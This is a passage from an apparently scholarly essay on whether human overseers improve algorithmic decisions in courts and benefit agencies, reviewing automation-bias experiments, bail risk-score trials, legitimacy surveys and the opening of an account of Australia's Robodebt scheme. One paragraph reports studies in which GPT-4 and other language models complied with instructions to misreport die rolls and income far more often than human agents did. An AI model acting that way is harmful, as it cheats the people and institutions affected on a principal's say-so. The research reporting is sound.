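A benefits officer's work also differs from choosing between gambles. She has to find out what happened and apply a rule to it, and her taste for risk may have little to do with how well she reads a file. The experiments compare people who will certainly bear the result with people who certainly won't, but in most public offices exposure means only that an official might one day be subject to the same kind of decision. *Other People's Money* (Vlaev et al.) came closer to role-reversibility by studying people who chose for others who also chose for them. But someone whose own payment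 depends on the person she is deciding for has a reason to please that person, while a juror has no reason to expect that the defendant will ever sit on a jury that tries her.

### A different decision and a better one

The draft study is good evidence that exposure can change decisions when the stakes are high, but it is much harder to tell whether the exposed members voted better. Members without sons at risk may have given too little thought to other people's sons, or members with sons at risk may have put their own sons' safety before the country's defence. Either would produce the gap that McGuirk and his co-authors found, and there is no record of which vote was correct on each measure.

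In 1941, for example, four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House voted by a margin of one to keep drafted men in service for another 18 months. The measure might well have failed if a few more members had had sons of draft age. Many people who would have welcomed the influence of having draft-age sons on senators' votes in 1970 would think it disastrous in 1941.

The researchers conclude that politicians who don't bear the consequences of war are more likely to support it, which suggests that exposure improves decisions. But they also treat a son's safety as a private benefit that can tempt a legislator away from what voters want, much as a payment from a lobbyist might. This is the old conflict between exposure and impartiality. The dispute over judges' daughters has the same difficulty, because no parent can serve as a neutral standard. According to the report on WRVO's site,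 anyone who calls judges with daughters biased could just as easily say that judges with sons are biased in the other direction.

Benefit decisions would be easier to study, because many of them have a right answer. If exposed officers wrongly refused 50 fewer people a year than their colleagues but wrongly paid 50 more, they would be more generous but no more accurate. To show better judgement, they would have to reduce one kind of mistake without adding as many of the other. Researchers could count both kinds of mistake by having reviewers re-examine the files without knowing who made each decision.

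If exposure only makes officials more generous, a designer can get the same result from software by lowering the score a claimant needs. Whoever decides how far to lower it is in much the same position as a member of Congress voting on the draft. The evidence about members' sons therefore applies more directly to the legislators and managers who set an agency's rules than to the clerk or program that applies them.

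None of this research tests the claim that exposure matters even when it changes no outcomes. Members with sons voted differently from members with daughters, but that claim doesn't depend on whether they did. Researchers could test Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's psychological claim, that role-reversibility makes people take judging seriously, by comparing how long exposed and protected officials spend on the same file and whether they notice a missing document.

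## Experiments and records on people who check algorithms

An agency that says a person makes the final decision relies on an overseer, someone assigned to check, correct or stop an automated decision. An overseer meets the demand for an exposed or accountable decision-maker only if she actually judges the case. In the 1990s, psychologists began using simulated cockpits to test how well people check machines. Later researchers studied the same question in courts, hiring and child protection.

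### Mistakes people make with an automated aid

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other information should lead one to reject it. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, when she follows a wrong instruction despite better evidence. An examiner at Veterans Affairs makes an error of omission if her software summary leaves out a crucial medical record and she never looks for it. She makes an error of commission if she has the record in front of her and still follows a summary that contradicts it.

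*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students did tasks that imitated flying an airliner. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for trouble. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

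Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Expecting a machine to make mistakes probably does little to protect someone who has stopped looking at the gauges.

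The aid still improved overall accuracy because it was right about most events. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency that measured only total accuracy would see an improvement and could easily miss how few of the machine's mistakes its staff were catching. The students were taking part for course credit and had a joystick to attend to, so the exact figures don't carry over to a benefits office, but a caseworker with a long queue also has to divide her attention.

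### Whether accountability makes people check

If overseers fail to check algorithms because they face no consequences for it, making them answer for their work should help. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested this with students. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task, in which 52 students had to identify enemies using an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable.

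The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters hadn't caused that feeling. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

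Pilots, like Aristotle's helmsman, are normally aboard the craft they steer, and they also answer to an airline and a regulator. An experimenter's request for an explanation may add little to these pressures. The same could be true of civil servants who already answer to managers and appeal courts. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) give another reason to expect little from such requests. In two experiments without automated advice, people who had to justify some of their judgements became less confident about them but no more accurate.

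The people who hold an overseer to account may care about something other than accuracy. If her manager asks only about the length of her queue, she has a reason to check less. The student experiments suggest that accountability can improve checking when the overseer expects questions about accuracy, but they don't show that adding a line about accountability to a job description will have the same effect.

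### Following advice selectively

Overseers may also follow a machine only when its output matches what they already believe. The political scientists Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for both this tendency and automation bias. They asked 605 Dutch people to imagine sitting on a school board, as ordinary citizens in the Netherlands can, and having to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The lowest score never belonged to the teacher with the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had.

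Participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score 11.5% of the time when an algorithm produced the score and 11.9% of the time when consultants did. A second experiment with 904 people also found no significant difference. Most participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, even though the researchers had described the scores as 95% accurate.

These results don't really contradict the cockpit experiments. The Dutch participants saw the score and the evaluation side by side in a small table and had nothing else to do, whereas Skitka's students had to notice the contradiction themselves while steering. People seem able to reject bad advice when the evidence against it is easy to see, which suggests that an overseer's workload and screen layout may matter more than her attitude to computers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people defer more to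 a machine than to a human expert, so an overseer who deferred far too much to both could show no automation bias on that test.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype about the affected person. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when the same teacher had a typical Dutch surname. This gap did not differ significantly between scores from an algorithm and scores from consultants. The evidence is fairly weak because the gap is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect goes in the expected direction.

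Civil servants did the opposite when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 of them in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal involving a discriminatory algorithm. These officials followed the score 4.8% of the time when it came from an algorithm and 8.6% when it came from consultants. Those of Dutch descent were also less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan surname (5.0%) than when she did not (8.3%). The researchers think the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible, since the rates for the two sources did not differ significantly among officials who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms. But there was no sample of civil servants from before the scandal, so the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between officials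 and the public. It also can't show how long the effect lasts.

In American experiments, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk estimate. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. People using an algorithm that treated both groups identically could therefore still widen the gap between them.

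*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) sets out three tests that Green and Chen proposed for such arrangements. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should be able to judge both their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and rely on it accordingly. They should also use it without bias towards any group. In Green and Chen's second experiment, on bail and lending, participants consistently passed only the first test. An overseer who can't tell a good prediction from a bad one may still become more accurate on average by relying on a good algorithm, but she isn't checking it. The participants were online workers, and judges may well do better.

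### Warning overseers about a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how people work with a system that the researchers openly described as likely to discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so each choice had a measurable result.

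One group of professionals chose without advice. A second got advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who chose without a program slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair program, while the generic program led to discrimination against both women and Italian applicants. A warning and a human choice together did not keep the program's bias out of the results.

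Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute this to automation bias. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time. They distrusted both programs, and most would have earned more by always following either one. They disagreed with the software very often but still passed on its bias, because they didn't disagree in the right cases. An agency therefore can't treat a high rate of disagreement as proof that its overseers are correcting the software's bias.

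Their pay also depended on the performance of one applicant they had chosen, so they had a personal stake in the results but no exposure to the consequences for applicants. The discriminatory program was more accurate in the researchers' tests, so a professional who cared only about money had a reason to use it. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Overseers at a public agency that rewards them for savings might likewise put savings before fairness.

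HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a more recent hiring experiment at the University of Washington, in which people's choices also reflected the bias of the AI system that advised them. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for unconscious bias. This is a modest gain, and the test may have worked partly because participants could tell from it what the experimenters were looking for.

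### Giving instructions to a machine

Automation may also change how people behave when they give the orders. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people privately watch a die roll and report the number, for one US cent per point reported. People could earn more by reporting a higher number than they saw. In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and others left the reporting to a program.

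About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% among people who had to write an explicit rule for the program, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". It was about 50% among people who chose example data for the program to learn from, and about 15% among people who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment produced almost the same figures. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

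A benefits manager could be in a similar position. She might never write a rule that refuses eligible claimants, because it would be illegal and a colleague might read it. But if the software has a setting that runs from "accuracy" to "savings", she can move it toward savings and let the program choose whom to refuse. Claimants would lose the same money either way. The die-roll experiments give a reason to make agencies state explicitly what they want their software to do. They don't prove that officials would act like this manager, because the stakes were a few cents and no claimant lost anything.

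Language models differ from people most in how they respond to dishonest instructions. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. The experiment found no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans. But when the instructions were to cheat fully, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The humans refused more often even though they could earn a bonus by complying. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, the machine complied 61% of the time and humans 26%.

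This supports the worry that replacing officials with software leaves fewer subordinates to refuse an improper order. Köbis and colleagues found that an explicit ban on cheating in the specific task most reduced the models' compliance with requests to cheat, but a manager who wants the cheating is unlikely to include that ban. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Newer ones may refuse more often, and an agency would have to test the one it uses.

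### Judges with risk scores

Field experiments in American courts have studied how judges oversee an algorithm in real cases. The Public Safety Assessment is a risk score that dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges who decide on bail. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that he will miss a court date, be arrested again or commit a violent crime. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score.

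An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and co-authors, found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, later examined 1,891 first arrests from the same trial. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had, so the judge did not simply follow it.

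It is harder to find out whether the score improved the judge's decisions, because nobody knows how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to solve part of this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases without bail 560 people who stay out of trouble, and with it 580. Because cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Whatever that number is, the score spared about 20 people from needless bail.

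In the trial, the score made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes, and the judge didn't reliably spot wrong recommendations. But following the score automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed more needless bail. The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and its decisions would have been less accurate than the judge's too. The judge had more information than either program, though, and the researchers describe their results as an illustration based on interim data.

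The choice between the judge and the score also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge if one needless bail order counts at least 1.63 times as much as one wrongful release. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, so the data did not clearly favour the score at any weighting.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges were much harsher than the score. Without the score, they imposed cash bail in 52.7% of all cases although the formula would have recommended release without it. When they saw the score, this fell to 46.1%. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to about 48%, much the same gain as in Dane County, although the score's recommendations were more lenient than the Utah judges' own decisions and mostly harsher than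 the Dane County judge's.

The figures don't show whether the Utah judges were right to be harsher. When the formula recommended release, people given cash bail were rearrested more often than people the judge released, but the judges may have chosen bail for people who were riskier in ways the score didn't capture. Imai and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't show what would have happened under the other decision.

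These decisions also show how little a human overseer can guarantee. Utah judges made them online from the charges, the arresting officer's short sworn statement and any criminal history they looked up. A human decided every case and often disagreed with the software, but there was no hearing where the defendant or a lawyer could speak or have questions answered. Pasquale's demand for a judge who can understand what prison is like does little good if the judge never meets the defendant.

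### How judges use scores over time

Court records cover longer periods than these trials, although other changes in the courts can affect them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentences in Virginia, which gave judges risk scores to help them decide who could safely avoid prison. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

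One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk. Youth does predict reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are less to blame. A researcher who counts only later crimes would call this leniency a mistake, but a judge would say that the risk of reoffending is only one of the things she has to consider. When an overseer disagrees with a score because of values, that is evidence that she is using her own judgment, and a more accurate score wouldn't remove the disagreement.

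A 2011 Kentucky law made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Stevenson found that more defendants were released at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. They also report that judges accepted low scores more readily for white defendants than for Black ones. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a similar white one. Discretion over a score can therefore allow both mercy for the young and prejudice against Black defendants, and an agency can't easily permit only the mercy. But it can record each override and the reason for it, and compare overrides across groups.

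### Catching a wrong score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection hotline staff use a score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the program calculated some of its inputs wrongly, so screeners saw miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used the fault to test whether the screeners noticed.

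The screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had independent grounds to disagree with the score. The researchers measured error against the score the model should have shown, which could also have been wrong about the child. The result comes from one county, where the screeners were experienced and the score was only part of what they considered.

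The Allegheny screeners had both the information and the authority to disagree with the software. Skitka's students also had information, from gauges that were never wrong, but they were too busy or too reliant on the aid to use it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely more on automated advice. An agency that cuts staff because software has made them faster may therefore leave the remaining staff too little time to correct the software.

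Overseers reduce the number of mistakes only if they correct more than they introduce. In the invented benefits agency, software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2,000 wrong. Suppose overseers correct 35% of these, about the share of wrong instructions that Skitka's students rejected. That removes 700 mistakes. If the overseers also wrongly overrule just 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, they add 980, and the total rises to 2,280. To reduce the total, they would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about 0.7% of correct decisions. This becomes harder as the software gets more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to find among more correct decisions.

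The calculation doesn't count the value of an overseer whom claimants can question, or one who is their fellow citizen. It also doesn't cover decisions where reasonable people can disagree about the right answer. But an agency that defends human oversight as a way of preventing errors should be able to report what share of wrong decisions its overseers correct and what share of right decisions they change to wrong ones.

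### Policies that assume oversight works

Many laws and policies require a human reviewer but do not require such numbers. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for vendors and agencies to shift the blame for failures onto front-line staff.

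Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the agency could go ahead.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The Allegheny screeners noticed wrong scores, and judges in Wisconsin and Utah often rejected recommendations. But frequent rejection doesn't show that people can tell when advice is wrong, and the judge in Dane County and the professionals in the European experiment showed no reliable ability to reject it in those cases. His proposal still seems right, because the evidence varies so much that an agency can't assume its own overseers will be among those who do well. The agency would also have to repeat the test when it changed the software. Screeners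 who can spot a wrong score may not notice what a language model's fluent summary has left out, and none of these experiments had public officials check such summaries on real claims.

### Overseers who could be on the other side

None of these studies varied the overseer's own exposure. Some experimenters made people accountable, and Gaudeul and colleagues paid all their participants according to results. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and co-authors (2019), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise, participants who were offered a reward for correctly predicting reoffending still didn't significantly change their predictions in response to the algorithm. Such rewards give participants a stake in the result but don't create exposure.

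Researchers could test whether people check a program's decisions differently when they are exposed to those decisions themselves. They might ask several hundred people to apply for a payment through a program that sometimes refuses eligible applicants, and also to check the program's decisions on strangers' applications. Half would learn that another participant would check their own application in the same way, and the other half that their payment was already safe. Nobody would review the person who had reviewed them, so that a wish to please would not be mistaken for an effect of exposure. The researchers would count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, to distinguish better checking from generosity.

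The experiment would need about 1,500 mistakes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 40% in the share of mistakes that overseers catch. Software with a 2% error rate would take about 75,000 decisions to produce that many, so the researchers would probably have to plant extra mistakes. Overseers might then become more watchful than they would be in an office where the software is nearly always right.

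## What surveys show about machine decision-makers

Besides counting the mistakes an overseer catches, researchers can ask the public whether a machine should decide at all. The answers measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief, right or wrong, that a decision-maker is entitled to decide. Courts and benefit offices depend on that belief, because people who think a procedure is unfair are less willing to accept its results.

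### The robot court experiments

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments on how fair Americans think a machine judge is. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people, using quotas for age, gender, race and politics to make the sample resemble the US population. Each participant read one of three stories in which John Smith, aged 25, loses his case. In one he asks an arbitrator for a $2,500 refund on a camera with a smudged lens. In another he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter after robbing a bank and waving a gun at a teller, who died of a heart attack.

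The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. When John had a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. When the reasoning was easy to follow, the human or algorithm used a flowchart, and John could work out how much each factor had counted. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7.

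On average the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that John could follow. The gap between human and algorithm did not differ significantly between the three stories, even when ten years in prison depended on a moral judgement. The kind of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. A human arbitrator in the camera dispute averaged 3.59, below the algorithm's average for bail (4.22) or for the prison sentence (4.42). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

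In March 2021 they repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. This time the gap was 0.58 points. The average ratings were:

| | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Survey respondents rated an algorithm that gave the affected person a hearing as less fair than a human who gave none. The difference disappeared only when the algorithm offered both a hearing and clear reasoning and the human offered neither. When both offered the same safeguards, respondents still rated the human as fairer. Even so, a machine with both safeguards might seem as fair as many benefit offices do now, since officials often decide from the file without a hearing and send letters that few claimants can follow. An agency could also keep its officials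 and make their letters clearer.

The gap is real but modest. In the second experiment, the type of judge and the presence of a hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings. The algorithm's average rating was slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants did not reject it outright.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap came from particular beliefs about the judge. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of it and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounted for 12%, and the belief that John had less chance to put his case for only 2%. If these estimates are right, the gap should shrink as people come to think machines are accurate. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. Participants had read that both the human and the algorithm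 were highly accurate, but still thought the algorithm made more mistakes. Some may have doubted its accuracy because they already disliked the idea of a machine judge.

Participants were not asked whether the judge could ever have been in John's place, which is what role-reversibility requires. The closest question was whether the judge understood his perspective, but a judge can understand a defendant without any risk of becoming one. The overall preference for humans does not show that participants cared about role-reversibility either, because a human judge differs from an algorithm in many other ways. A better study would compare two humans, such as a local judge and a foreign contractor whom no American court could ever try. If participants rated them equally, that would suggest they care about having a human judge, not about whether the judge could trade places with the defendant.

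### Groups that trust machines more

Surveys of the American public have mostly found a preference for human judges. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole and 42% thought it acceptable. It also describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng in which participants generally disapproved of AI judges, although racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than other participants did.

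Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked 1,800 Black, Hispanic and white Americans about judges making bail and sentencing decisions. Participants generally rated judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI as an aid. But Black participants trusted the AI-assisted decisions more, and thought them fairer, than white and Hispanic participants did.

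One likely reason is that Black Americans have less confidence in the human alternative. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than white people. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic Americans also report less trust in the courts but did not show the same confidence in AI. Black Americans may also trust AI more than other groups do without preferring it to a human judge. Their confidence in AI may be misplaced, because research cited by Fine and colleagues found that the outputs of language models reflect covert negative stereotypes about speakers of African American English.

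A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, gives more general reasons why people might trust a machine. An AI judge isn't friends with the other side's lawyer and doesn't need to win re-election. These reasons favor a judge with less at stake, much like the old rule that nobody should judge their own case.

People also seem to object less when the machine only assists. *The Rule of Law or Robots* reports a nationally representative survey in Kenya, where respondents considered a judge who relied on computer-generated legal research no less legitimate than one who relied on a human assistant's. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that the benefits of AI in legal consultation and mediation outweigh the risks (averages of about 3.3 out of 5). They were more doubtful that AI recommendations are fair, unbiased and trustworthy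 (an average of 2.9). Neither result is strong evidence of how people would view a program that can refuse someone bail or income.

### People who claim benefits

Most people who answer such surveys will never face the decision they are asked about. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared people who receive benefits with people who don't. In the first study, 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, considered an AI program that would decide benefit claims one to six weeks faster than public servants but would wrongly reject more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved.

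On the 100-point scale, claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. Opinion polls can easily hide such a difference. If non-claimants averaged 50 and claimants 44.1, a sample with one claimant in five would average 48.8, close to the average for non-claimants, whom the program will never assess.

A second study, of 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them on Universal Credit, found almost the same gap, 5.7 points. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, participants still slightly preferred the humans, with an average of 45.4. Better performance might therefore not remove this preference. That gives some support to the view that people value human decision-makers for more than their results, but only weakly, because the preference is small and some participants may not have believed that the AI was equally accurate.

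Dong and colleagues also asked participants to predict the other group's answers. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, even though they earned money for accurate predictions. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon.

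Someone who expects to claim benefits soon is exposed to benefit decisions in much the way the older writers wanted, and the argument from knowledge implies that she should understand claimants better than someone with a secure income. The British result counts against this only for predicting an average attitude towards AI, which is different from knowing how hard it is to get a letter from a former employer in ten days. Still, an agency that wants to know what claimants think of its software should ask current claimants rather than rely on staff who used to claim.

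In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared about accuracy almost as much as non-claimants did but gave speed only about half as much weight. These systems are often promoted as faster, so officials may be offering claimants something they value less than other taxpayers do. Both groups misjudged how much the other cared about accuracy, so it was less clear than in Britain that claimants were better at understanding the other group.

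Claimants' caution can be compatible with the greater trust that Black participants showed in AI-assisted judges. In the first two studies the AI replaced the official and usually made more mistakes, whereas the judges in the American courtroom study still made the decision. A person could welcome a risk score as a check on a biased judge but refuse to let an error-prone program decide alone.

Attitudes towards the software are also tied to attitudes towards the government. In the British study, the trade-offs that made people least willing to accept the AI would also most damage their trust in the government. Harper and Weber (2023), in *Fiduciary Responsibility*, argue that people are more likely to accept such systems if they think the institution running them is competent and honest. They apply this to predictive policing in Los Angeles, where they think the police department failed in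 several ways to earn that trust, though they did not survey residents.

### Approval and entitlement

Even if surveys found that nearly everyone was happy for a machine to set bail, this would not show that the machine, or the people who control it, were entitled to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on technology often confuse legitimacy with public belief in it. In a country that barred women from juries, most people might have thought all-male juries legitimate. Similarly, the claim that police have no right to identify suspects by facial recognition is a moral one, and a poll in which most people approve of the practice doesn't refute it.

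Stone and Mittelstadt give several reasons the public may be especially likely to misjudge automated systems. People stop questioning institutions they deal with every day. Software looks objective, and large amounts of data make it more impressive. Companies often keep their programs secret, so outsiders can't inspect them. These would all make people too trusting, but people can also be too suspicious, as participants in the robot court experiments may have been when they doubted the algorithm's stated accuracy.

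Many surveys don't ask whether the decision-maker is entitled to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar between who may hold power, how they should use it and for what ends. Asking whether John's procedure was fair is asking how power was used. If a passer-by called Joe gave John a careful hearing and explained every step of his reasoning, the procedure might be excellent, but Joe would still have no right to keep John in jail. Someone has to explain why this decision belongs to a magistrate and not to Joe. When an agency buys software, it also has to explain why a vendor's staff may settle questions that the law had assigned to officials.

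Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible answers. The first, consent, often fails because people can't understand or avoid these systems. The second, reasons that all citizens could accept, is useful but leaves many questions open. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about the third, democratic authorisation, in which the public grants the power through its political institutions. A favourable survey can't replace that authorisation, because respondents only give an opinion, often about an imaginary case, and can't withdraw the power later if the system works badly.

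Public opinion still matters. The post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that if the public won't accept a particular kind of judging, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if the public's view is irrational. *Algocracy in the Judiciary* (Flórez Rojas, 2025) holds that legal legitimacy requires both normative correctness and social acceptance. Stone and Mittelstadt think perceived legitimacy is useful partly because disapproval can force institutions to change, citing the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple. On any of these views, widespread rejection is a practical reason to hold back. It does not prove that a decision-maker lacks the right to decide, since a public that refused to accept women as judges would have been wrong.

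### Reassurance without judgement

If people mainly want to see a human or to have a hearing, an agency can satisfy them without improving any decision. Chen and colleagues warn that officials could use their results to manipulate the public by holding long hearings that never change the outcome or giving soothing but false explanations. The ratings in their study could not have detected such manipulation, because participants read that John had a hearing and lost but could not tell whether anything he said could have made a difference.

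A human who signs decisions without judging them could mislead people in the same way, and could harm them by discouraging appeals. Suppose the invented agency's software wrongly refuses 1,500 eligible people a year and every appeal by one of them succeeds. If 40% appeal when told that a program decided, 900 wrongful refusals remain. If only 25% appeal because an official's name on the letter reassures them, 1,125 remain. Claimants might then rate the agency as fairer in a survey, although 225 more of them had lost money they were owed.

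It is uncertain whether claimants are so easily reassured. In the British study, Dong and colleagues told some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed them, but the promise did not significantly change how willing they were to let the AI decide. A promised appeal may affect people differently from a letter that appears to come from an official who has already considered their case.

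## Reports of public systems that harmed people

Courts and official inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have examined systems that demanded money from people who often did not owe it, and have documented much of what officials knew at the time. These cases provide evidence about real programs, whereas people who answer surveys usually judge hypothetical ones.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to look for overpaid benefits. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement with claimants, explained how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The software took a claimant's earnings from tax records, divided them evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with the income the claimant had reported for each fortnight.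 If the figures differed, it sent a letter asking the claimant to confirm or correct them. Claimants then had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they couldn't, the system treated the averaged income as real and could send them a bill.

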